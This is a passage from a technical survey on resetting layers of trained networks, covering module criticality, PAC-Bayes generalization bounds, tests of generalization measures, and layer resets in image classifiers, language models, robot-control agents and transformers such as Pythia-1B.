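With 11 values of $\alpha$, up to ten values of $\sigma$ and five noise draws, this takes up to 550 evaluations per module. The 21 modules of ResNet-18 would need up to 11,550, compared with 21 for resetting each module once.

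Starting from the trained weights, moving back, and stopping at the first failure may be faster, and it works if error rises steadily along the line, as Chatterji and colleagues found for a critical and a non-critical module of their ResNet-18. But Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, moved whole blocks of a ResNet-18 along a similar line and found that the loss for some blocks first rose on the way from the initial to the trained weights. For such a block, going partway back can be worse than going all the way, and a search that stops at the first failure would miss the usable region near the initial weights.

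Batch normalization may explain the disagreement. Vlaar and Frankle used it in their main experiments and saw no such barriers in networks trained without it, and the ResNets in the criticality experiments did not use it either. In any case, a steady path is not guaranteed. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) identifies several training choices that systematically prevent one when all the weights of a network move together.

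### Two critical modules with different criticality

Suppose training moved two modules, A and B, each a squared distance of 100 from their initial weights. The table uses invented numbers to show the largest noise each module tolerates at several points on the line, and the resulting ratio.

| $\alpha$ | Largest $\sigma$, A | Ratio, A | Largest $\sigma$, B | Ratio, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 4,444 | 0.021 | 226,757 |
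| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3,600 | 0.02 | 202,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 1,736 | None | – |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 400 | None | – |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2,500 | None | – |
| 0 | None | – | None | – |

Module A has a criticality of $0.2^2 \times 100 / 0.1^2 = 400$, and module B has $0.9^2 \times 100 / 0.02^2 = 202{,}500$. Both fail at $\alpha = 0$, so a single reset would label both critical. But A needs only a fifth of its training while B needs nine tenths, which accounts for a factor of about 20 in the ratio of their criticalities. B also tolerates only a fifth as much noise, which accounts for the other factor of 25.

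The best point for module A is farther from its initial weights than $\alpha = 0.1$. The module still works at $\alpha = 0.1$, but only if its weights are five times as precise, and the need for more precision outweighs the benefit of the shorter distance.

Squaring makes the contrast between A and B look very large. The square roots are easier to interpret, with A 20 noise widths from its initial weights and B 450 from its own.

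Real networks contain layers like A, such as the feed-forward sub-layers in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* that needed only a modest share of their trained weights. Distance from initialization alone would not distinguish A from B either. In real networks, neither that distance nor the spectrum of the weight matrices identified the critical modules.

### From counting weights to measuring distance

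Zhang and colleagues made a first attempt to connect resets with generalization, using a parameter-counting argument that leaves the reset weights out of a bound on test error. One of its limits is that someone must name the robust layers before seeing the training data.

Zhang and colleagues gave two answers to this. First, robust layers appear in such regular places that the architecture is usually enough to predict them. Second, one can make $K$ guesses and keep the best, with a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of $K$. Even if $K$ includes all 70 trillion groups of the 46 blocks in ResNet152, its natural logarithm is about 32. A more basic weakness is that counting is all or nothing, so a layer that needs a fifth of its training counts as much as one that needs all of it.

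PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count with a continuous penalty. They apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution called the posterior, which may depend on the training data. The penalty is the KL divergence between the posterior and a prior, a distribution that must be fixed before training.

For each module, Chatterji and colleagues use a Gaussian prior centered on the initial weights. This is allowed because the initial weights contain no information about the data. The posterior is a Gaussian centered on $\theta_i^\alpha$ with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If the prior has the same standard deviation, the KL divergence for the module is

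$$\frac{\alpha_i^2\,\lVert \theta_i^F - \theta_i^0 \rVert_F^2}{2\sigma_i^2},$$

which is half the ratio in the definition of criticality. Moving far from the initial weights raises the cost, and so does requiring precise values.

The full theorem also optimizes the width of the prior over a list of values fixed in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $m$ training examples, the expected test error of the moved and noisy network is at most

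$$\hat{R}_{\text{noisy}} + \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{4}\sum_i k_i \ln\!\left(1 + \dfrac{\alpha_i^2 \lVert \theta_i^F - \theta_i^0 \rVert_F^2}{k_i \sigma_i^2}\right) + \ln\dfrac{m}{\delta} + \tilde{O}(1)}{m-1}}.$$

Here $\hat{R}_{\text{noisy}}$ is that network's expected training error, $k_i$ is the number of weights in module $i$, and $\tilde{O}(1)$ stands for smaller terms. Since $\ln(1+x) \le x$, each module's term in the sum is at most its criticality ratio. If modules A and B had 100,000 weights each, their terms would be about 399 and 110,700, while their ratios are 400 and 202,500.

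To get from the noisy network to the one people use, Chatterji and colleagues assume that moving the weights back toward their initial values and adding noise never improves test error. They conjecture that this holds for almost any realistic data and any weights that known gradient methods find. The assumption agrees with the steady rise in test error they saw in ResNet-18, but it could fail in a network that has trained for too long. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that networks trained on chest X-rays did best on new images before the end of training, then got worse. In such a network, weights partway back toward their initial values might well do better than the final ones.

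The bound also uses a different criticality from the one in the definition. It requires training error to stay below $\varepsilon$ when all modules move and receive noise at once, whereas the definition tests one module at a time, which makes the search far easier. In many networks, resetting modules together does much more damage than resetting them one at a time, so criticality is probably higher when measured jointly.

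Even with the lower number, the guarantee is nearly useless. The lowest network criticality in any of the CIFAR10 experiments was about 100,000, for a narrow ResNet18, with 50,000 training images and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Leaving out the smaller terms, the bound on test error is

$$0.1 + \sqrt{\frac{100{,}000/4}{49{,}999}} \approx 0.81,$$

or 81%, when random guessing gives 90%. Chatterji and colleagues also derive a version without noise, in which matrix norms determine the tolerance, but such bounds are looser still.

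Such a weak guarantee can still rank networks correctly. Intuitively, a network that stays near its initial weights can represent fewer functions, so it has less room to fit quirks of the training set. But an untrained network has zero criticality and does equally badly on training images and new ones, so low criticality is a good sign only in networks that already fit the training data.

### The test on nine architectures

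To test the ranking, Chatterji and colleagues trained nine networks on CIFAR10 and again on CIFAR100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. On each dataset, they stopped training all the networks at the same training loss and computed network criticality with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The table compares network criticality with the generalization gap (test error minus training error). DenseNet121 is a convolutional network in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, and the two fully connected networks (FCNs) have two hidden layers each.

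| Network | CIFAR10 gap (points) | CIFAR10 criticality (millions) | CIFAR100 gap (points) | CIFAR100 criticality (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4.61 | 0.22 | 30.6 | 1.6 |
| ResNet34 | 6.3 | 0.17 | 29.3 | 1.4 |
| ResNet50 | 6.6 | 0.18 | 31.1 | 1.9 |
| ResNet101 | 6.4 | 0.63 | 25.5 | 1.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 7.8 | 0.41 | 35.3 | 2.6 |
| VGG11 | 8.51 | 0.28 | 43.5 | 0.24 |
| VGG16 | 7.47 | 0.27 | 32.69 | 4.6 |
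| FCN I (5,000 and 1,000 units) | 29.83 | 5.7 | 57.59 | 12 |
| FCN II (10,000 and 2,000 units) | 26.45 | 6.2 | 53.17 | 23 |

Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs the two rankings place in the same order minus the number they place in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and unrelated rankings average 0. Nine networks form 36 pairs. Ranking them by criticality put 28 pairs in the correct order and 8 in the wrong order on each dataset, for a $\tau$ of 0.55.

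Criticality scored highest on both datasets, but it put only three or four more pairs in the right order than the next-best measure. On CIFAR10, the next best was a PAC-Bayes measure that adds noise around the trained weights without moving them back, which scored 0.42. On CIFAR100, it was the squared distance from initialization, at 0.33. Measures based on matrix norms or the number of weights scored between −0.53 and 0.16.

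On CIFAR10, the authors list ResNet34, ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG11 and the larger fully connected network as misranked. In their results, however, ResNet101 is the most out of place, with the third-smallest gap but the seventh-lowest criticality. ResNet18 has the smallest gap but the third-lowest criticality.

On CIFAR100, criticality put the four ResNets in the right order but reversed VGG16 and DenseNet121, and also the two fully connected networks. The worst error was VGG11, which has the lowest criticality but the third-largest gap, and is in six of the eight wrong pairs. Its criticality is also slightly lower on CIFAR100 than on CIFAR10, while every other network's is at least twice as high. This one network can change the result a great deal, since $\tau$ would rise from 0.55 to 0.78 if its printed value of 0.24 million were a misprint for 2.4 million. The published $\tau$ of 0.55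 does match the value as printed.

The two fully connected networks have the opposite effect. Their gaps are far larger than the others', and 14 of the 36 pairs compare one of them with a convolutional network. Criticality orders all 14 correctly, as do both of the best rival measures. The fully connected networks also used batch normalization, unlike the rest. Criticality still leads among the seven convolutional networks alone, scoring 0.33 on each dataset, while the PAC-Bayes measure falls to about 0.10 on CIFAR10 and distance from initialization falls to −0.05 on CIFAR100.

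A random ranking of nine networks would score at least 0.55 about 2% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain that result. But a random ranking of seven would reach 0.33 about 19% of the time. The two datasets also don't confirm each other independently, because the architectures are the same. The experiment is decent evidence that criticality separates convolutional networks from fully connected ones, but weak evidence that it can be used to pick the better of two good convolutional networks.

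Network criticality failed to predict the generalization gap in a smaller experiment, in which Chatterji and colleagues trained ResNet18 at four widths, the largest with eight times as many channels as the smallest. On CIFAR10, the gap shrank with every increase in width, from 6.27 to 2.88 points, while network criticality rose from 0.10 million to 0.67 million. Criticality therefore ranked the networks in exactly the reverse order, with a $\tau$ of −1. On CIFAR100, $\tau$ was −0.66. Every other measure they tried also failed, and they left the problem open.

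Network size is probably part of the cause. The widest network has about 64 times as many weights as the narrowest, and its squared distance from initialization is almost four times as large. The noise vector for a given $\sigma$ is also about eight times as long, because it covers more weights. The result is hard to reconcile with the finding that wider networks have more robust layers. Width is also one of the first things a designer might want to choose with such a measure.

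### What larger comparisons suggest

The larger comparisons test measures related to criticality rather than criticality itself, but they give good reason to distrust a ranking of nine networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR10, using every combination of three settings for each of seven choices, including depth, width, batch size and optimizer. Distance from initialization had a $\tau$ of −0.263 across these networks, compared with 0.38 on the nine CIFAR10 networks. A PAC-Bayes measure based on the size of the weights had a $\tau$ of 0.293.

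Jiang and colleagues also showed that a measure can have a fairly high $\tau$ without explaining much. A measure that ranked networks only by depth, and ordered those of equal depth at random, would score 0.362. To detect such cases, they computed $\tau$ within groups of networks that differed in a single choice, then averaged over the seven choices. The depth-only measure scored just 0.11 on this test. The same test isn't possible for the nine architectures, because they differ in depth, width, connections and normalization all at once.

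Averaging can also obscure failures in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examines 24 measures and finds that each one always predicts the wrong direction of change in at least one setting. The width experiment may be such a setting for criticality.

Vlaar and Frankle found reasons to doubt the intuition that an easy path back to the initial weights indicates good performance. Training on less data, or without random changes to the images, lowered the barriers for individual blocks but reduced test accuracy. Making the network deeper raised the barriers and improved accuracy. Vlaar and Frankle did not add noise or compute criticality, so their results count against the intuition more than against the measure.

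Zhang and Louis (2025) argued in *Position* that many measures computed from trained weights are fragile, meaning that small changes in training can alter them greatly while test error barely changes. One of their examples is a PAC-Bayes measure built around the initial weights, so it is closely related to criticality. In a ResNet-50, this measure kept growing after the network had classified every training image correctly when trained with Adam, but stayed flat when trained with gradient descent and momentum.

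They propose testing any new measure with different optimizers and step sizes, and checking that it is higher for harder data and settles once training error reaches zero. Criticality does fairly well on the data check. It rose from CIFAR10 to CIFAR100 for eight of the nine networks, and it was higher for a ResNet18 trained on partly corrupted labels. By contrast, a PAC-Bayes measure that Zhang and Louis tested gave nearly the same values for MNIST, CIFAR10 and a dataset of clothing images. The other two checks are unresolved for criticality, because Chatterji and colleagues repeated only their rewinding test with Adam.

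The criticality measure may be somewhat fragile because it depends on how weights are scaled between layers. As Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, one can multiply the weights of one ReLU layer by a constant and divide those of the next layer by it without changing what the network computes. Suppose the constant is 10, and that before rescaling, the second layer's trained and initial weights were equally long and at right angles. The trained weights are now a tenth as long and tolerate a tenth as much noise, but the initial weights have not changed. At $\alpha = 1$, the layer's criticality ratio becomes about 50 times larger.

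### Revised and related measures

Neyshabur and colleagues revised the definition in 2020, partly to deal with scale. They made the noise proportional to the norm of the module's weight matrix, so modules with larger weights receive more noise. They also used the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, instead of the final weights, as the starting point for the analysis, and found that this worked better. They measured criticality both along a straight line back to the initial weights and along the path through the checkpoints from training.

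Plots along both paths were informative about a module, and they looked similar whether they showed training error, test error or the gap between the two. In networks trained from random weights, the width of the valley changed at a transition point along the path. Neyshabur and colleagues could not tell whether the module had entered a different low-error region there. They used the revised measure mainly to compare modules in fine-tuned networks, where modules nearer the output had narrower valleys.

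They note that the link to generalization still holds, because the proof does not depend on where the path starts. But using validation accuracy to choose the starting point is a problem when the measure is used to predict generalization. Jiang and colleagues require that a complexity measure have no access to validation data, since that data reveals part of what the measure is supposed to predict. The revised version is therefore better suited to comparing modules within a network than to ranking networks. All the training experiments in the 2020 paper used one architecture, ResNet-50, so they do not test the ranking again.

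Other measures do not use the initial weights. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) defines "module robust criticality" as the most that a small change to a module's weights can reduce the network's resistance to adversarial examples. The size of the change is limited to a fixed fraction of the module's norm, which makes scores comparable across layers. Fine-tuning a module with a high score is likely to damage that resistance.

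*Layers Matter* (2026) measures how critical a layer is by its curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the layer's weights move a tiny distance in the worst direction. Estimating it takes about 10 to 20 steps per layer, each requiring roughly as much compute as a few gradient computations. The method doesn't need checkpoint 0, so it works on downloaded models. In a pretrained ResNet-50, the first residual stage was the most sensitive part, with a curvature of 3,167, and the output layer was the least sensitive, at 23.5. In a vision transformer, the curvature of the most sensitive part was only 27 times that of the least sensitive.

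A layer with low curvature can still fail to survive a reset. Mason-Williams and colleagues reduced a pretrained ResNet-34 to chance performance by re-randomizing its output layer, which is the part with the lowest curvature in ResNet-50. Curvature describes only the region near the trained weights, and a reset moves the weights far outside that region.

The size of the change also matters for predicting generalization. Cheng and colleagues paired four measures of sharpness (how much small weight changes raise the loss) with four measures of complexity. Sharpness over a larger range of changes often explained differences in generalization much better than curvature at a single point. This supports using criticality, which is measured by increasing the noise until the error reaches a set limit.

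They also got much better results by keeping sharpness and complexity as two separate numbers than earlier work got by merging them. Criticality merges distance and noise into a fixed ratio, but the search already produces $\alpha$, $\sigma$ and the distance for every module, so an experimenter can report all three alongside the ratio without extra computation.

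## Using resets to find where learning took place

Resetting a layer normally undoes everything it learned, so it can't show which layers learned one particular thing, such as a new task or a set of false labels. Researchers have therefore reset layers to their pretrained weights, which undoes only what the layers learned afterwards. They have also scored different kinds of examples separately to see which predictions depended on the reset layer.

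Both versions test whether the trained network depends on the change that training made to a layer. They don't directly show where the network stores what it learned, because a network can depend on a layer that stores nothing relevant, and it can still work after losing a layer whose information is also stored elsewhere.

### Fine-tuned image classifiers

Neyshabur and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained on chest X-rays, some starting from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. Resetting one module at a time gave much the same pattern as in ordinary classifiers, including a critical input convolution. The exception was the final linear layer, which became critical in the fine-tuned network.

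Neyshabur and colleagues say only that they expected this. A likely reason is that the X-ray labels differ from the ImageNet classes, so the final layer can't keep its pretrained weights and starts out random. In a network trained from scratch, the lower layers can adapt to a random final layer, as in the two-layer example. Pretrained layers usually change less, so the final layer has to adapt more.

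Neyshabur and colleagues found narrower valleys near the output using their graded measure of criticality. They take this as evidence that layers near the input compute general features that carry over to the new task, while layers near the output become specialized. The similarity between a layer's outputs before and after fine-tuning supports this, falling from 0.62 at the input convolution to 0.05 at the last stage on a scale from 0 to 1. The input convolution was critical even though its output had changed least, so the damage from a reset is a poor measure of how much a layer learned.

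### Language models after further training

In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) used resets to find where a language model lost an ability. They continued training Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, on text in 32 languages. Accuracy on reading comprehension questions fell from 69.9% to 60.2%. Translation improved from 33.3 to 53.7 on ChrF, a score out of 100 that compares short sequences of characters with those in a human translation. Ahuja and Blevins then reset six neighboring layers at a time to their weights from before this training. The table shows how each reset changed the retrained model, with layers numbered from 0.

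| Layers reset | Comprehension (points) | Translation (ChrF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.26 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.75 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.47 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.28 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.50 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.00 |

Resetting layers 10 to 15 recovered more than half of the lost comprehension but made translation worse. Resetting layers 27 to 32 hardly affected comprehension but badly damaged translation. Which layers hold the important changes therefore depends on the task being tested.

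The last two rows show how hard it is to trace damage to a particular layer. Both resets include layers 28 to 32, but one lowers the score by 18.5 points and the other by 8. Perhaps the changes to layer 27 were especially important for translation. Or perhaps the trained layer 33 works badly with input from reset layers, so resetting it too reduces the damage. Resetting only layers 28 to 32 would help distinguish these explanations.

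If changes to a group of layers caused the loss of comprehension, freezing those layers during training should prevent it. Ahuja and Blevins froze layers 10 to 15 while training a separate model on each of five language families. These models averaged 71.1% on comprehension, compared with 69.6% without freezing. However, this is weak evidence that the six layers are special, because the unfrozen models had lost almost no comprehension, and averaging the weights of all five, without choosing any layers, also gave 71.1%. For translation, they chose layers 5 to 10. Resetting these after training raised the family models' average from 44.1 to 45.2, but freezing them during training lowered it to 43.1.

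*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar difference in models fine-tuned on English math problems. Training all the weights and then resetting some worked better than freezing weights from the start. The paper's explanation is that many weight changes help optimization but are unnecessary in the finished model. A layer may therefore have contributed to learning even if resetting it does no harm.

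Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, base a claim about where learning took place on much smaller effects. They exchanged blocks of layers between the original and fine-tuned versions of the same model. In OLMo2-13B, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by 0.001 and 0.002 respectively. Replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They suggest that the new knowledge may be mainly in the middle layers, and they report the same trend in other models and tests. But even on MMLU's full set of about 14,000 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.004, which is larger than any of these changes.

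They also tried training only part of a model. Training one middle segment of OLMo2-7B gave a score of 37.5% on school math problems, compared with 28% for training all layers. The middle layers may well be a good place to add new learning, but learning from ordinary fine-tuning could still occur elsewhere. They found that the weights changed most in the last layers.

### Medical images

Pretrained weights can help a network learn a new task because they contain learned features and because their size and spread suit further training. To separate these benefits, *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* compares networks that start from ImageNet weights, from random weights with the same mean and variance as the ImageNet weights in each layer, and from a standard random initialization. The experiments cover two vision transformers and two convolutional networks on five medical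 datasets, with five runs of each setting. The datasets range from 3,662 retinal images to 327,680 images of lymph node tissue.

The table shows results for ResNet50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer. The retinal score measures agreement with the correct disease grade, and the X-ray score is the area under the ROC curve. A perfect score is 1 for both.

| Network and images | Standard random weights | Pretrained statistics only | Pretrained weights |
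|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, retina | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| ResNet50, retina | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| DeiT-S, chest X-rays | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| ResNet50, chest X-rays | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |

DeiT-S gained far more from the actual weights than from their statistics. ResNet50 gained less, and almost nothing on the X-rays.

To find out which layers benefit, the researchers also gave the first few blocks pretrained weights and the remaining blocks only pretrained statistics. After fine-tuning, they reset each layer to its own starting values. Networks with pretrained weights throughout had few critical layers. In vision transformers with a mixed start, critical layers often appeared at the boundary between the two kinds of weights, and the layers after the boundary were robust. ResNet50 had critical layers at the end of the network and where the image representation changes scale.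 Pretrained weights helped ResNet50 least on the two largest datasets, and they also made the least difference to its robustness there.

The paper treats robustness as a sign that the network reuses pretrained features. Feature reuse can't explain the robust layers beyond the boundary, because they started with random weights. Other tests suggest that the transformers barely used these layers. In one, the researchers classified each test image by the labels of the 200 training images that produced the most similar outputs at a given layer. Accuracy rose sharply in the critical layers and then leveled off. In another, a DeiT with only its first five blocks did about as well as one with all 12.

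If resetting a layer to its pretrained weights does no harm, the old features may suit the new task, or the layer may contribute little to it. Removing the layer helps to distinguish these cases. Comparisons between starting weights also need care, because the networks differ in accuracy before any reset. On retinal images, a DeiT-S that starts from statistics alone scores 0.721, so its score has less room to fall than that of one that scores 0.894.

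### Memorized labels

Earlier studies had concluded that the first layers of a network learn general patterns while the last few memorize individual examples. Maini and colleagues tested this using images with random false labels. Nothing in such an image predicts its label, so a network can give that label reliably only by memorizing the example. They trained a ResNet-9, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer for 50 epochs on CIFAR10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then rewound one layer or block at a time.

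On CIFAR10, accuracy on the false labels stayed below 20% until epoch 30. If memorization took place in the last layers, returning one of them to its weights from before that point should make the network forget the false labels. But rewinding the final layers had little effect. Largely the same layers mattered for false and correct labels, and their position varied with the architecture and dataset. In the ResNet-50, the third stage mattered most on CIFAR10 and the fourth on MNIST.

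The overlap limits what these resets can show. If a reset ruins all predictions, lower accuracy on the false labels isn't evidence about memorization in particular. False-label accuracy far below chance would be more informative. With ten classes, random guesses match a false label 10% of the time, but a network that has lost the false labels and still classifies the images correctly almost never matches them.

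Maini and colleagues reset one layer of a ResNet-9 to its initial weights and retrained only that layer, for up to 20 epochs, on the correctly labeled images. For most layers, the network then gave nearly all the mislabeled images their false labels again, although the layer had been retrained without those images. The other layers must therefore contain enough information to produce the false labels.

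Failure to recover the false labels proves little about whether the reset layer had memorized them. Many settings of a layer fit the correctly labeled images, and retraining may find one that doesn't pass on what the other layers memorized. When Maini and colleagues retrained the fifth layer on MNIST, accuracy on the false labels rose above 70% before ending below 10%. They point out that only a recovery is conclusive, though their appendix still calls layers 4 and 5 important for memorization. Even a full recovery shows only that the network can recall the labels without the layer's original weights, since those weights may have duplicated information stored in other layers.

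Measurements during training also suggest that memorization is spread across layers. The false labels made up 10% of the data but contributed about as much to the size of the gradients as all the correct labels together, and their contribution was similar across layers. The false labels influenced every layer, even though most layers could be reset individually without much harm to the finished network.

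Maini and colleagues next set the most influential units (or whole channels, in convolutions) to zero one by one until the network changed its answer for a given image. On average this took 5.1 removals for falsely labeled images and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones, and the units were scattered over several layers. Each memorized label may therefore depend on a few units. But the network may also assign lower confidence to its memorized answers, which would make them easier to change wherever the information is stored.

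Networks trained to keep memorization in known places provide better evidence. In each layer, some units were always active, while others were active only for particular training examples. Turning off the example-specific units after training removed nearly all memorization of the false labels, as the accuracies (%) below show.

| Dataset | Correct labels, before and after | False labels, before and after | Test images, before and after |
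|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 99.2 | 100 → 0.1 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.9 → 95.8 | 99.6 → 1.4 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

Accuracy on the false labels ended well below 10%, so the networks had forgotten those labels but still recognized the images. Training can therefore confine memorization to chosen units, though ordinary training may not. Such a network would also help check a reset test, because the experimenter knows in advance where the memorized labels are.

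Results for unusual images with correct labels are harder to interpret. When Maini and colleagues retrained any one layer on typical images only, the network also classified the unusual ones correctly. They conclude that memorization of unusual images is spread even more widely across layers. However, the retrained layer may have learned enough from typical images to classify unusual ones without memorizing them, which is impossible with random labels.

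### Robot control

Dai and colleagues provide a clear example of a layer that a network uses but hardly needs to train. They trained agents to move two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, to a target seen through a camera. Some agents trained with domain randomization, which keeps changing the colors and textures of everything except the target to prepare them for unfamiliar surroundings. Some agents received the positions and speeds of the arm's joints as well as the camera image. Every agent had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, an LSTM (a recurrent layer that carries information from one moment to the next) and an output layer.

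For each of the eight conditions, Dai and colleagues rewound the layers of the best of five agents and measured how often it failed to reach the target. The later layers usually worked with weights from a few epochs into training, and the output layer of the Fetch agents worked even with its initial weights. Agents trained with randomization were less robust to rewinding to early checkpoints, which suggests that their layers kept changing in useful ways for longer. In the hardest condition, Jaco with randomization and no joint information, every layer needed its training, but that agent failed about 20% of the time even before any reset. Because they tested only one agent per condition, some of these differences may be specific to a single run.

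Resetting the LSTM to its initial weights did little harm in nearly all the agents. This doesn't prove that they didn't use memory. To test whether they did, Dai and colleagues held the LSTM's state at its average value, which stops it from carrying information forward but still lets the current image through. The table gives success rates (%) averaged over all five agents.

| Arm and inputs | No randomization, normal → constant state | Randomization, normal → constant state |
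|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera | 100 → 98.8 | 98.3 → 65.8 |
| Fetch, camera and joints | 100 → 99.0 | 99.7 → 83.8 |
| Jaco, camera | 99.5 → 91.9 | 65.0 → 42.2 |
| Jaco, camera and joints | 99.5 → 94.3 | 99.1 → 74.6 |

With a constant LSTM state, agents trained with randomization lost between 16 and 33 percentage points, so they did rely on memory. Yet the reset showed that training the LSTM was mostly unnecessary. Apparently a random LSTM can carry information forward well enough if the other layers have learned to use its signals.

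### Needing a layer and storing something in it

A reset can point to the wrong layers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network gives a training example a certain false label whenever its score for that label exceeds 2. Layers A and B each store the label and add 3 to the score, and layer C only passes the total on to the output. Resetting A or B alone leaves a score of 3, so the answer stays the same, but resetting C destroys it. The test therefore marks A and B as robust and C as critical, although only A and B store the label.

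Different controls address the different ways in which a reset can mislead.

| Question left open by the reset | Control experiment |
|---|---|
| Does another layer hold a copy? | Reset both layers together, and check that unrelated predictions survive |
| Can the other layers supply the information? | Retrain the reset layer without the examples in question |
| Does the network use the layer at all? | Remove the layer or hold its state constant |
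| Does the damage come from a mismatch between layers? | Let a small part of the network adapt on unrelated data, then test again |

A network may also store something it no longer uses. *Lost but not erased* (2026) searched for such traces in speech models that learned one language and then switched to another. Resetting layers and measuring current performance could miss these traces, so the researchers measured how quickly the models relearned the first language. To find which layers gave the models an advantage in relearning, they exchanged groups of layers with matching models trained only on the second language.

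Two models can represent the same information in different forms, so a transplanted layer may fail even if it contains the right information. The researchers therefore trained only the first and last fully connected parts of the transplanted layers for 2,000 steps on the second language before testing relearning. If a model that never had the advantage gains it from the transplanted layers, this is more direct evidence that those layers store it than damage from a reset would be. It still isn't conclusive, because the transplanted layers might just be easier to retrain.

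Another approach is to copy internal states between networks instead of changing weights. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this to study how fine-tuning improved two language models' handling of negated statements. In Apertus, copying the fine-tuned model's layer 10 states at the words after the statement into the original model transferred 96% of the improvement. Copying the states at the statement itself transferred at most 23% at any layer. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning had changed how the middle layers represented the statement itself, and the original model's upper layers could already use the new representation correctly. Resetting weights can't easily separate these cases, because a model can give the same wrong answer whether a layer fails to produce the information or a later layer fails to use it.

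## Resetting layers in transformers and language models

Resetting one of a transformer's weight matrices to its initial values usually leaves the model working, and resetting it to new random values does only slightly more harm. The clearest exceptions are the parts at the start and end of the network, but resetting some matrices inside the blocks also does severe damage. The main evidence on both kinds of reset in a language model comes from Mason-Williams and colleagues, who tested them on Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights.

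### The parts of a transformer

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two sub-layers. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. In the standard design, a block with input $x$ computes

$$h = x + A(N_1(x)), \qquad y = h + F(N_2(h)),$$

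where $A$ is attention, $F$ is the feed-forward network, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are normalization steps. Pythia models compute both sub-layers from $x$ and add both results to it.

For each position, attention computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of the available positions, turns the matches into shares that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. An output matrix then transforms the result. Many models store the query, key and value weights as one large matrix. The feed-forward network has two matrices. The first lengthens each position's list of numbers, usually by a factor of four, and the second returns it to its original length after a nonlinear step.

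If an embedding has $w$ numbers, the query-key-value matrix has $3w^2$ weights, the attention output matrix has $w^2$, and each of the two feed-forward matrices has $4w^2$. Skip connections bypass all four matrices, so the input $x$ still reaches the next block after a reset. No skip connection bypasses the embeddings or the output layer, which turns the final numbers into a score for each token.

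Normalization in a transformer recomputes its statistics for each token, so a reset can't leave outdated averages behind as it can with batch normalization. It has a learned scale, which normally starts at one, and often a learned shift, which normally starts at zero. An experimenter could reset only these parameters, but none of the experiments below did.

### Both resets in Pythia-1B

Few published language models come with their initial weights, but EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, released checkpoints from throughout training, including checkpoint 0.

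Mason-Williams and colleagues reset the four large matrices in each of the model's 16 blocks, one matrix at a time, once to its initial values and once to new random values. They tested the model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The intact model had a loss of 2.576, or a perplexity of about 13, and its top prediction for the next token was correct 47.7% of the time. The table shows accuracy after a reset, averaged over the 16 blocks.

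| Matrix reset | Re-initialized (%) | Re-randomized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, query-key-value | 42.2 | 41.6 |
| Attention, output | 42.7 | 42.4 |
| Feed-forward, first | 33.3 | 32.2 |
| Feed-forward, second | 41.1 | 41.0 |

In Pythia, fresh random weights were worse than a matrix's initial weights for every type of matrix, but by at most one percentage point. The gap was similarly small in speech Conformers, but about 86 points for the fourth layer of the digit classifiers. The rest of Pythia evidently depends very little on the random values a matrix started from. Because each matrix in Pythia was tested with only one fresh draw, it is hard to say whether the small difference is real.

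Mason-Williams and colleagues say that re-initialization typically preserves accuracy. That seems generous, since average accuracy fell by 5 to 14 points. For comparison, GPT-2 Large has about six times as many weights as GPT-2 and is only 4.8 points more accurate on the same articles.

The size of a matrix doesn't explain how much damage resetting it does. The two feed-forward matrices are the same size, yet resetting the first lowers accuracy more than twice as much as resetting the second. The attention output matrix is a third the size of the query-key-value matrix, but resetting either one does about the same damage.

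### GPT-2 and a vision transformer

Mason-Williams and colleagues report only re-randomization results for GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and the vision transformer ViT-Base, averaged over ten draws per matrix. ViT-Base divides a photograph into square patches and processes each patch roughly as a language model processes a token. The table shows the average accuracy loss in percentage points, with the Pythia results for comparison.

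| Part re-randomized | Pythia-1B | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Large | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, query-key-value | 6.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Attention, output | 5.2 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
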